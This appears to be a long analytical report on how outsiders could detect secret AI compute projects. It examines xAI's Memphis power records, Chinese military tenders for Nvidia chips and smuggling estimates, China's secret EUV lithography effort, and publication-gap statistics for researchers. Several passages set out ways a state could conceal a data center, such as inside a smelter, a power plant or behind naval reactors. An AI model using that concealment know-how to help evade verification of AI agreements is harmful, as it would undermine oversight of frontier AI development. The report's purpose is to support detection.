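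That headline is a little unfair, because some of the gap was growth. The company's own figure of 27 dated from January, and the 59 from July. According to Mississippi Today (2026), xAI added 19 between late March and early May and told the state regulator about them, although it did not have to. No rule required anyone to publish the number as it rose.

### Who holds the records

Memphis was a good place to investigate because MLGW belongs to the city and the TVA to the federal government, so both hold open meetings and answer records requests. Elsewhere in the United States, a private utility may have agreed not to name its customer. A data center's monthly electricity use is usually confidential wherever it is. The next table lists the main traces of a load of 100 MW or more.

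| Trace | Who holds the record | Public access in the US | Public access in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to join the grid | Utility, grid operator | Often, where a public board or regulator must approve it | Rare; state-owned grid companies keep the files |
| New lines and substations | Utility, land and environmental agencies | Usually, in permits and images | Notices for many ordinary projects; images of all |
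| Gas supply | Pipeline company, local gas utility | Daily deliveries from interstate pipelines, but not a local utility's sales | Rare |
| Air permits, smokestack readings | Environmental agencies | Yes, apart from exempt sources | Many large polluters must post readings online |
| Heat | Whoever takes the picture | By satellite, plane or drone | In practice by satellite only |
| Voltage and frequency | Grid operators, owners of sensors | Mostly confidential, with some private sensors | Confidential |

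Local governments in China post environmental reviews of new substations, and Epoch AI used a local completion notice to date a building at Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. But China's rules allow agencies to withhold anything that involves state secrets, and anyone who flew a thermal camera over a sensitive site would risk arrest.

National electricity statistics are too coarse to reveal a 130 MW data center, which would use about 1.1 terawatt-hours if it ran all year, roughly 0.01% of China's consumption. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest energy monitoring as a way to find undeclared data centers. They note that economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to look for exaggeration, but that method works for errors across a whole economy. Wasil and colleagues accept that coarse measurements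 may catch only large violations, and the grid data they have in mind might have to come from spies.

Satellite pollution readings have the same weakness. The law center's timeline cites a study based on NASA data that found 3% more nitrogen dioxide over Memphis after xAI arrived. The center also thinks the turbines were probably the city's largest industrial source of smog-forming nitrogen oxides. If so, even a source that large raised the satellite average only slightly, although residents could see and smell the pollution.

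### The pulse of a training run

Training can disturb the grid. Thousands of chips work through a step together, then wait while they exchange results, so their power use falls and rises at the same time. In their 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta's engineers reported swings of tens of megawatts when chips paused together or a job started or stopped. An aluminum smelter draws power more steadily, and a chatbot service's power use follows its users' daily activity. Regular, sharp swings are therefore one of the few electrical signs that can help show what a building is doing, as well as how much power it uses.

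A data center's power swings are hard to detect from a distance. Frequency, the rate at which alternating current reverses, is the same across a whole connected grid, and anyone can measure it from a wall socket. But a 50 MW swing would shift the frequency of the eastern US grid by about two thousandths of a hertz, well within its normal variation. Someone who already knew the rhythm of the swings might find them in a long recording, but a secret project would be unlikely to publish that rhythm.

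Voltage disturbances are stronger and more local. Bloomberg reported in December 2024 that sensors Whisker Labs had put in American homes recorded most of the worst distortion within 50 miles of major data center activity. This suggests that data centers contribute to it, but those areas also have many homes, factories and old wiring that could cause distortion. The utility supplying a data center has much better instruments, but its readings are private. Operators can also smooth out swings in power demand by installing batteries or running pointless calculations during pauses, and many have a good commercial reason to do so because utilities dislike the swings.

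### Hiding inside a factory

An ordinary factory would be a poor place to hide a large AI data center, because the power upgrade would be hard to conceal. The Electrolux plant that xAI took over had an 8 MW supply. xAI's initial upgrade to 150 MW, nearly 19 times as much, involved a new substation, a rebuilt line and a vote by the TVA's board. xAI needed this upgrade even though the building already had a road, a gas main and an industrial address.

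Heavy industry is a more promising cover. A Nucor steel mill shares an industrial park with xAI. A mill that melts scrap in an electric arc furnace can draw around 100 MW while the furnace is on, about as much as a site with 100,000 H100s. But the furnace stops every hour or so to pour and reload, so the utility would see a hidden data center as a large steady load beneath the mill's fluctuating one. Outsiders would not see the meter, though if somebody at the utility talked, they could learn that the mill was still buying electricity at night or during a strike.

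An aluminum smelter is better cover. It takes about 14 megawatt-hours to make a metric ton of aluminum, so a plant that makes 500,000 tons a year draws about 800 MW continuously. A 130 MW data center would add 16% to that. Someone who knew both the plant's electricity use and its output would calculate more than 16 megawatt-hours per ton, which is poor for a modern smelter but normal for one from the 1980s. The United States has only a few working smelters, and regulators, unions and traders know each of them well. China makes more than half of the world's aluminum, so an extra 130 MW could be hidden there among dozens of plants if the state-owned grid company kept quiet.

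The smelter would hide the electricity use but not the cooling equipment, chip deliveries or staff. Molten metal gives off its heat through hot gases and roof vents, while computers need rows of chillers or cooling towers, which would look out of place beside a smelter. The chips would still have to arrive, and several hundred engineers would need a reason to work there. A state could instead close part of the smelter and take over its power supply, with no need for new lines. Commercial operators have done this openly. The Bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas, which SatVu photographed in infrared, is on the site of a former Alcoa smelter. The sign to look for would then be a plant that has stopped selling metal but still has live power lines, which a thermal image can help identify.

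### Going off the grid

At Southaven, xAI came close to building a private power station without requesting any power from the grid. Regulators allowed it for a year on the ground that the turbines were temporary and sat on trailers, and in July 2026 Mississippi let 13 of them run past the deadline, according to News From The States' *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026). A government could go further, because the Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a federal site's emissions when the country's paramount interest requires it. That would remove the permit that outsiders usually look for.

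The turbines would still need fuel. Supplying 130 MW takes about 30 million cubic feet of gas a day, as much as more than 150,000 American homes use. In Memphis, xAI paid for an 8-inch connection to the existing main. Interstate pipeline companies must post their scheduled deliveries at each connection, so a new customer of that size would appear in public data, possibly under a meaningless name, if it took gas straight from such a pipeline, but not if it bought from a local utility. The turbines would also be visible and loud. Neighbors in Southaven complained, and in Memphis a watchdog group filmed plumes that a former regulator thought were drifting off the property, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025). On a large military base, though, the nearest neighbor might be ten miles away.

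Wasil and colleagues mention another way to hide a data center, which is to put it inside a power plant. Its electricity never passes through a public meter, and people expect to see smoke and steam there. In the United States, the plant's records might reveal it, because most plants report the fuel they burn and the electricity they send out. A 600 MW plant that kept 130 MW for itself would seem to need 28% more fuel for each unit of electricity it sold, unless its owner falsified the forms. Outsiders have less data on plants in China. In 2018 the research group Carbon Tracker used the vapor in satellite images to estimate how hard Chinese coal plants were running, but that sort of estimate is too coarse to show that a large plant is diverting 130 MW.

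Naval reactors need no pipeline and emit no smoke. By public estimates, the reactor in a US attack submarine delivers about 30 MW to the propeller, so a 130 MW site would need four or five. One reactor from a Nimitz-class aircraft carrier, rated at about 550 MW of heat, could roughly supply the site alone if fitted with large enough generators. Russia has publicly done something similar with its floating power station Akademik Lomonosov, which carries two reactors adapted from icebreakers and supplies up to 70 MW of electricity to an Arctic port. Journalists followed the vessel for years before it got there.

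A reactor also makes the heat problem worse. Naval plants are about 25% efficient, so producing 130 MW of electricity takes some 520 MW of heat. Nearly all of that heat ends up in the surroundings, four times as much as from the computers alone. A naval base could pump it into the sea, where the warm water would be hard to distinguish from that of the reactor ships already at the pier. But reactors are scarce, and a navy would notice if four or five were missing from its submarine program. This option suits a state that has spare reactors, time and a strong reason to avoid its own utilities, and very few states have all three.

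### A load without a use

The best possible record of a secret site's electricity use, covering every second of a year, would set a ceiling on the site's computing. An outsider who also knew the chip type could estimate how much calculation the chips had done. Wasil and colleagues think such an estimate is feasible, at least roughly. Without the chip type, the estimate would be as imprecise as those based on cooling alone.

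An observer could learn even less from the record about the computing's purpose. Sharp pauses would suggest training rather than Bitcoin mining, but they would look the same whoever the model was for. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably use power consumption to classify what chips are doing when a well-resourced state is trying to fool them, and inspectors would have far better data than a journalist.

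People knew that Colossus trained Grok because Musk said so, but a lawsuit over the turbines in Southaven led the government to disclose a military use of Grok. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked a federal court to throw out the NAACP's suit on the ground that Colossus 2 mattered to national security. Its filing said that the US military had used a government version of Grok in operations in Iran, and a Pentagon official described Grok's role in targeting and intelligence, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. On October 19 Judge Debra Brown refused the request and wrote that the national security concerns were not relevant to the case. Eleven days later she also rejected xAI's claim that its turbines were exempt because they were mobile, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026).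 Getting permits for the turbines might have avoided both the lawsuit and the disclosure.

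## Chinese military purchases of Nvidia chips: what tenders and trade records show

Chip purchase records can point to who is using the chips as well as what was bought. Utility papers in Memphis helped outsiders estimate how many chips xAI was running, but xAI was already known to own the site. Researchers have searched Chinese contracts for signs that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, is buying Nvidia's AI chips despite US export controls. They have found hundreds of requests, but those with a known quantity are for far too few chips to train a leading model. However, smugglers seem to have brought enough chips into China for several projects to train such models, and outsiders know very little about who has them.

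### Why chip purchases leave records

Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a license to sell the most powerful ones to China, and a year later it extended the rule to slower versions that Nvidia had designed to comply with it. Before the restrictions, buying these chips was hardly evidence of a secret project. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, studied an earlier set of Chinese military purchases and concluded that probably none of the AI chips would have needed an export license. Under the new rules, a buyer had to disguise the same order, and prosecutors had a reason to investigate it.

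The PLA advertises many of its orders. In January 2015 it opened a procurement website, partly to help private companies enter the defense market, according to IBTimes UK's *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent*. China's state defense conglomerates have struggled to develop AI, so the PLA publishes tenders to attract commercial suppliers that have not worked with it before (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026, *China’s Military AI Wish List*).

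Trade data from other countries can show shipments on their way to China. Company registers show who owns a supplier, when it was founded and what it used to sell, so a researcher can notice when a food trader suddenly becomes a chip distributor.

### WireScreen's 3,800 records

One such food trader appears in a study by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. The study, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), covers more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a chip model. The A100, which the United States barred from sale to China in October 2022, appears in 177 records, and its slower export version, the A800, in 70. The newer H100 appears in 58 and its export version, the H800, in 17. The supply network consisted of 374 firms, ranging from large listed companies to one-employee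 shells that existed only to bid on contracts from a single blacklisted buyer.

The largest contract was worth 396 million yuan, or about $55 million. The National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the US trade blacklist since 2015, awarded it to the distributor Digital China for a cluster of 474 servers. WireScreen's announcement doesn't give the chip model or the number of chips per server.

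Some records show what the chips were for. In January 2024 a Beijing unit of the Cyberspace Force, the PLA's branch for cyberwarfare, asked for four servers with A100 chips that had to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Other buyers were more discreet. A signals intelligence unit in Nanjing included four Nvidia workstations in a $354,000 construction contract, according to The Wire China, a magazine that shares a founder with WireScreen. Military buyers often asked for servers from approved Chinese brands with Nvidia chips inside, so that the purchase looked domestic in the records.

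WireScreen has a commercial interest in showing that its data can expose such purchases, and it gives the full report only to people who request it. WireScreen says in its announcement that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips, but the records document suppliers agreeing to deliver them, not the deliveries, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). John Costello, who wrote the report, nevertheless told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. Contract awards don't support so strong a claim, although it would be surprising if none of the suppliers had delivered anything in seven years.

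Not all of the 540 records represent violations. Nvidia could legally sell the A800 to ordinary Chinese customers for about a year, and the 70 records for that chip date from that period. Some of the A100 records presumably predate the ban. The same order may also appear more than once. The New York Times reported that the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a cyber research body, failed to fill some of its tenders for American technology and had to post them again in another form.

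### What the Georgetown researchers found

The Georgetown center's own research on military tenders supports WireScreen's basic claim that PLA units kept asking for restricted chips. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. But McFaul and Bresnick say that they cannot assess from these documents how much the PLA uses American chips, and that many tenders require domestic technology. Their conclusion is more cautious than Costello's and fits the evidence better.

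The Georgetown dataset used by Probasco and colleagues has more than 9,000 AI-related PLA tenders from 2023 and 2024. Most of the tenders they reviewed had fairly small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting with AI. None of those reviewed was for a major weapons system.

PLA units also asked for systems built on models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. In August 2025 one unit sought a DeepSeek model for translation, document writing and flight path analysis, and an earlier tender from Anhui Province was for a cyberwarfare training system that could connect to DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick say that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models. If the PLA had a much better secret model, these units would presumably have preferred it. This is only weak evidence against a secret project,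 because its managers would be very unlikely to share their model with a provincial unit that publishes its tenders.

### Universities, transit countries and Megaspeed

C4ADS, a nonprofit research group in Washington, looked for chips by combining Chinese government documents, Southeast Asian trade data and company ownership data (C4ADS, 2026).

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, for $1.7 million, between July 1, 2025, and January 15, 2026, based on chips named in Chinese contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. The chips were usually a small part of a much larger order, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products. For example, a state telecommunications institute ordered four A100s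 for a "refined communications management platform". Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to operate a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract.

The researchers found 50 shipments of restricted chips in the trade data. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million and went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

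The ownership data concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Bloomberg and *The New York Times* have reported to be Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware. Its Nvidia imports from 2022 to 2025 totaled $4.6 billion, and most of them may be legal. The researchers found that some of the people who ultimately own Megaspeed may have ties to China.

C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the flow of chips, because its search of government records covered about six months and it counted only chips named in the documents and trade data. These are sound reasons to think the true number is higher, but they don't show how much higher. A contract for "one AI server" might include eight of these chips or none. Using the same method in 2024, C4ADS found only 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips in more than 100,000 procurement documents.

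### The chips that went missing

Much larger quantities are unaccounted for at one importer, Megaspeed. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but that Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) treats the missing 50,000 as about 111,000 H100e. They may have gone to China, or they may have been in a warehouse, in transit, or somewhere Nvidia didn't check. Epoch's model allows that none may have reached China.

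In March 2026 American prosecutors announced an even larger case, the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro, on charges that he ran a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that servers worth $510 million reached China. Epoch AI estimates the whole scheme at about 141,000 H100e, although its model allows for the possibility that only half of the servers got there.

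Epoch estimated total smuggling in two ways. The first starts from known and alleged cases, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of chip dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reselling controlled chips is not illegal in China, so dealers can advertise and reporters can interview them. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

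The weakest part of the first calculation is its estimate of how much smuggling is detected. Epoch assumes between 10 and 80%, with a median of about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch's second calculation avoids this problem but relies on what dealers tell reporters. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) provides some support for the size of the gray market. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but they call the data patchy and likely unreliable.

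### Sixteen chips and a hundred thousand

Nvidia has used the small quantities in the tenders to dismiss WireScreen's study. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, and the company told The Wire China that the idea that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" (the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) was silly. The PLA asked for far more than a few dozen, since the A100 alone appears in 177 records. But Rizzo has a point about scale. The 540 records would have to average 185 chips each to reach 100,000, and those with published quantities are mostly for between four and a few dozen.

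The table compares the quantities in the records with a cluster of 100,000 H100e, which is about a tenth of OpenAI's data center in Abilene. Where the source gives only a price, the quantity is an estimate based on $30,000 per H100.

| Evidence | Quantity | H100e | Share of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One PLA laboratory's request, May 2025 | 16 H100s | 16 | 0.02% |
| Universities' purchases, July 2025 to January 2026 | 56 chips | 56 if all were H100s | 0.06% |
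| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | $13.4 million | About 450 | 0.4% |
| The defense university's 474-node cluster | $55 million | About 1,800 | 2% |
| Megaspeed's missing chips | 50,000 chips | 111,000 | 111% |
| Alleged Supermicro scheme | $2.5 billion | 141,000 | 141% |
| Epoch AI's median for all smuggling through 2025 | About 470,000 chips | 660,000 | 660% |

The estimate for the defense university assumes it spent all $55 million on chips and nothing on servers, cables or storage. Even so, its 1,800 H100s would need nearly 14 years to match the computing that 100,000 could do in three months. A cluster of that size could train specialized military models, adapt a DeepSeek model or simulate weapons, but it would be too small for the university to keep up with the leading AI companies.

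Tenders therefore reveal ordinary buyers, such as a university that needs four chips for a laboratory, follows the normal purchasing rules and may not consider the purchase secret. PLA laboratories would be buying small numbers of Nvidia chips whether or not China had a secret AGI project, so the likelihood ratio of such a tender is about 1. A public tender for 50,000 chips from an unnamed military buyer would be much stronger evidence, but a secret project would not publish one.

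Smugglers have moved enough chips into China to supply a secret project, but the buyers are mostly unknown. Commercial demand could explain all of the purchases, since China's AI companies have good reason to want every smuggled chip they can get. One broker arranged an order of 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. According to Epoch AI, the order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection under Nvidia's rules, to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly. Estimates of how many chips a government could divert to a hidden project are subject to the same uncertainty.

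Investigators may never learn who uses most of these chips. Open-source researchers found Western chips in Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers collected the wreckage. Grunewald and Fist point out that nobody in China has a similar reason to collect evidence of smuggling. Chinese law and an agreement between the two countries also reportedly limit what US export officers can investigate in China.

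### Renting chips instead of buying them

A buyer can avoid most of this trail by renting time on someone else's chips. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a contract worth 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) to Paratera, a company that sells computing time, according to WireScreen. The chips stay in Paratera's data centers, and military users send their jobs over a network. McFaul and Bresnick report that in July 2024 another PLA unit asked for 10 million hours of supercomputer time and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia chips. Universities with military ties have also tried to rent H200s, a newer Nvidia chip, according to Bloomberg.

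These contracts are small too. At an assumed $2 per hour for an H100, $2.8 million would buy 1.4 million hours, or about 160 chips running for a year. But a buyer could rent far more chips without any new shipments. At the same price, 100,000 H100s for three months would cost about $440 million, and the only records would be a payment and a log file, both inside China. A state could avoid even the payment by ordering a technology company to set aside part of its capacity.

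Chinese users can also rent chips abroad. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba train models on American chips in data centers outside China. Epoch AI excludes this arrangement from its smuggling estimate because US rules generally permit it, with restrictions on who the customer is and what the computing is for. Renting is a poor option for a secret state project because the foreign owner of the machines could see how much computing the customer used, and the host government could demand access or cut the project off.

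### Chinese chips and missing tenders

A project that used only Chinese chips would not need smugglers. The New York Times reports that Chinese rules encourage the military to buy domestic products and that the PLA has awarded contracts to companies whose products run on Huawei's AI chips. Supply is the main difficulty. Bresnick cites a forecast that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026 and says this amounts to less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected millions of Huawei chips, perhaps because it also counted older models.

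On the rough assumption that each of the 750,000 chips has half the performance of an H100, the year's output would equal 375,000 H100e. A secret project that took 100,000 H100e would use more than a quarter of it. This would not appear in foreign customs records, but Huawei's other customers would notice that their orders were late. In a country short of AI chips, an unexplained shortage at the companies that normally get them may be a better clue than anything in a tender.

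Researchers are also losing access to the records. In September 2022 China's internet regulator began enforcing rules that require reviews of major data exports. In 2023 the company database Qichacha began asking users for a Chinese phone number, and another, Tianyancha, would not open outside mainland China, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). Georgetown researchers wrote in TIME that China had also cut off foreign access to contracts, patents and dissertations. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American think tank studies, some based on this kind of data, had helped prompt the restrictions, and CSET says the newspaper named it among those think tanks.

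By early 2026 the tenders that Probasco and colleagues had studied were no longer online. The researchers quote them without citing the documents, partly because of their sensitivity, so others have to ask for the sources before they can check a quotation. Some records remained accessible, since C4ADS found contracts from as late as January 2026. But a future drop in published tenders for Nvidia chips will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the PLA has stopped buying them or that it has stopped publishing the tenders where foreigners can read them.

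Public tenders have never covered all of the PLA's purchases, because some of its tenders are classified. The South China Morning Post's *China's military disqualifies procurement company for 'serious risks' of leaked secrets* reports that a company ranked among the top ten bidding agencies for classified projects in 2017 later lost its right to handle military procurement over the risk of leaks. An AGI project would probably buy through classified tenders. Some published records also hide the buyer's name, which generally means the buyer is a sensitive state body, according to The Wire China. Such a record indicates that a sensitive organization bought something, but there are many of these organizations and few would be building AGI.

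### Countries that make or host the chips

Trade records are most useful for countries that have to import all their AI chips. Russia has no chipmaker that could supply a large AI cluster. According to Grunewald and Fist, Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped Russia nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million in six months. Reporters could find those shipments because the chips had to cross borders and the middleman's business had nothing to do with computers. A Russian cluster of 100,000 chips would need more than ten times as many.

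The United States would leave far fewer traces of this kind. Its government could order chips from Nvidia or AMD without an export license, a smuggler or a shell company, and the officials who enforce the export rules would work for the same government as the buyers. American companies must tell investors when a single customer accounts for at least 10% of revenue, but a $3 billion order would be well below that level at Nvidia. A secret project could also use chips that a cloud company had already bought. Outsiders would have to find the project through its employees, its suppliers or the building that houses it.

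China designs and makes AI chips but not enough of them, so its companies still have reason to buy American ones. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, although by June 2026 Beijing had not approved the imports. If legal sales grow, a Chinese cloud company could openly buy thousands of chips and let the state use them, and this would look like an ordinary commercial purchase.

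For chips made in China, the foreign records would come from an earlier step, the purchase of manufacturing equipment. Bresnick writes that China still depends on foreign companies for advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Few companies sell these machines, and governments watch their exports closely. If China could build them itself, outsiders would lose one of their last ways to track its chip production through company records.

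## China's secret chip-machine project: hiring under false names, and scientists who stop publishing

China has been secretly trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use EUV light to print the finest circuits on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. ASML says it has never sold one to a customer in China, and since 2018 the United States has pressed the Netherlands to block such sales. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype. The project relied on a small number of people with rare experience, as an AGI project might, so it is a useful test of what recruitment and careers can reveal about a secret project.

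### What the insiders described

Reuters relied mainly on two people with knowledge of the project, who said that former ASML engineers had built the machine by reverse engineering. The team finished the prototype in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory, where it fills nearly a whole factory floor. ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. After failing to match that size, the team made its version many times larger to get more power. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

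Many of the recruits were Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML. One veteran received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the compound, he recognized former colleagues who also had aliases, and he was told to use those names. A second person confirmed the false cards. Nobody outside was supposed to know what the team was building or that its members were there.

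Retirement was good cover because nobody is surprised when a retired ASML engineer drops out of professional life. European privacy law also limits how far the company can track former staff. Industrial engineers tend to publish little, so few of these people would have had a publication record that noticeably stopped.

### What an outsider could have seen

Some of the report's facts came from records that anyone could have read before December 2025.

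| Fact | Where Reuters got it |
|---|---|
| The Shenzhen laboratory, the prototype and its stage | Insiders |
| False names | Insiders |
| About 100 recent graduates taking parts of old machines to pieces, each filmed at a desk | Insiders |
| Huawei recruiters approaching ASML staff since at least 2020 | Two ASML employees |
| A drive since 2019 to hire chip experts from abroad, with bonuses from 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) | Government policy documents |
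| An optics institute in Changchun offering "uncapped" pay to lithography researchers | Job call on its website |
| Eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months from one Shanghai team | Patent filings |
| Older ASML equipment on sale in China in October 2025 | Online auction listings |

The public records showed that China wanted lithography experts and was paying well for them. This was unsurprising, since self-sufficiency in chips was a declared national goal. No public record in the table pointed to Shenzhen or showed that a complete prototype existed. According to Asia Times, Chinese media reported in March 2025 that Huawei was testing an EUV machine in Dongguan, the city next to Shenzhen. Readers had little reason to believe this at the time, because claims of Chinese chip breakthroughs are common and many come to nothing.

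The best-known recruit, Lin Nan, has kept publishing. Formerly ASML's head of light source technology, he leads the Shanghai team with the eight patents. By 2022 he had published a review of EUV light sources, *Research Progress and Development Trend of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Source* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022), under his new Shanghai affiliations. According to Zhang (2025), who also mentioned Lin's time at ASML, Lin's team reported in March 2025 that it had turned 3.42% of a laser's energy into EUV light, while commercial machines need 5.5%. Lin's page at Beihang University lists five papers from 2026 and invites students to join him.

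An analyst looking for lithography experts who had stopped publishing would have missed Lin, whose papers showed roughly how far one Chinese team had got with one component. Reuters reports that he was recruited through the national hiring drive but does not place him in the Shenzhen laboratory, so analysts may learn little about that machine from his results.

### What later reporting confirmed or disputed

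No other outlet seems to have independently confirmed the Shenzhen prototype. Trivium China, in *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025), read the Reuters report more narrowly, as describing a prototype light source, a difficult first step toward a full machine. Reuters had called the prototype operational, meaning that it produced EUV light. Jacobs, in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*, called it a "nonfunctional patchwork" of scavenged parts, meaning that it couldn't manufacture chips, which Reuters had also reported. Jacobs relied on an article in Tom's Hardware and on how hard such machines are to copy, not on anyone who had seen this one. In August 2026, James, in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, still described an EUV prototype that had produced no chips.

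A separate allegation surfaced in June 2026. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that one of its EUV machines might have reached China, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Reuters' *US tells ASML it's concerned*. ASML denied shipping any such machine, or any part designed for one, to China, and said that it makes few of them and that its employees must constantly maintain them. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reported that people had ridiculed the rumor. A month later no supporting evidence was public, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). It argues that even a complete machine would not give China the suppliers, maintenance skills and years of trial and error behind it.

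Reporting on older technology is consistent with Huawei acting as coordinator. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites the Financial Times' finding that Huawei funds China's lithography suppliers. The flagship machine from that effort uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which prints coarser patterns than EUV, and depends on lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. Insiders who spoke to Reuters also blamed optics for the EUV prototype's slow progress.

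Reporters used insider information and public records to identify the company that makes China's new DUV machines. In July 2026 the news site The Information reported that an unnamed state-backed firm in Shanghai had started production. Reuters then cited a source who identified the firm as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in an article The Straits Times ran as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. Company records showed that Aishengna dated from August 2023, had 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital, and belonged to two state-owned shareholders. Corporate and recruitment records listed it at the same Shanghai address as Yuliangsheng, a known lithography start-up. It had no website. A company with that much capital and no public presence is worth a reporter's attention, but searching the register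 for such companies would probably also turn up many ordinary state holding firms.

Some of China's EUV work is public. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source in October 2026 and promised to commercialize it within three to five years. Experts she cites doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, notes that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that publicity attracts funds. The same pressure could lead people on a secret AI project to boast, but their announcements would be a poor guide to its progress.

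### How to search for missing AI researchers

Georgy Flerov inferred an American bomb project in 1942 from a lack of new fission papers, and a modern analyst could use software to look for a similar gap. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to use this approach in AI or any other sensitive field, though the parts of the method exist.

The analyst would start with a list of researchers. *Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities* (2023) built one for nuclear science to predict how scientists' expertise would change, not to find people who had vanished. It searched for papers with terms such as "enriched uranium" and kept authors with at least 20 publications, which left about 3,300 scientists. The AI list would be longer. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers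 are relevant to frontier AI. A 20-paper minimum would also be too strict for AI, where many good engineers are in their twenties.

The analyst would next work out how long each person normally goes between publications and flag anyone whose current gap is unusually long. The analyst would then look for flagged people who used to work together and check whether any of them had reappeared at a new institution. Gaps in the data make that check difficult. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026), which traces the movements of Russian and Ukrainian scholars, reports that OpenAlex, a large free database of research, lacks an institution for 56% of works. Many Chinese researchers also have identical names in the Latin alphabet, so software can merge two people's publication records and hide a disappearance.

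Studies of related questions have the same limitation. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) measures how security policy has changed international collaboration, and acknowledges that an analysis of published papers cannot detect classified research. A gap analysis would treat missing papers as evidence of such research, but it would still show only that somebody had stopped publishing.

### How many gaps would coincide by chance

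If a researcher averages three papers a year, published at random times, the chance of no papers in a given 12 months is e^(−3), or about 5%. For a researcher who averages one paper a year, it is e^(−1), or about 37%, so looking for scientists who have stopped publishing is only useful for prolific authors.

Now suppose that an analyst follows 10,000 researchers who each average three papers a year, sorted into 500 groups of 20 close colleagues. If the silences are independent, the chance that at least k members of a group are silent in the same year is

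P(k or more) = the sum, for j from k to 20, of C(20, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(20−j)

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from 20. For k = 4 this comes to 1.6%, so about eight groups a year would have four or more silent members although nobody had gone anywhere.

Scientists do not stop publishing independently of one another, because companies often hire several colleagues at once. The last column of the table assumes that companies recruit from 10 of the 500 groups and that 40% of those groups' members publish nothing that year as a result.

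| Silent members in a group of 20 | 5% chance of silence | 10% chance of silence | 5%, plus hiring from 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 8 groups | 67 groups | 18 groups |
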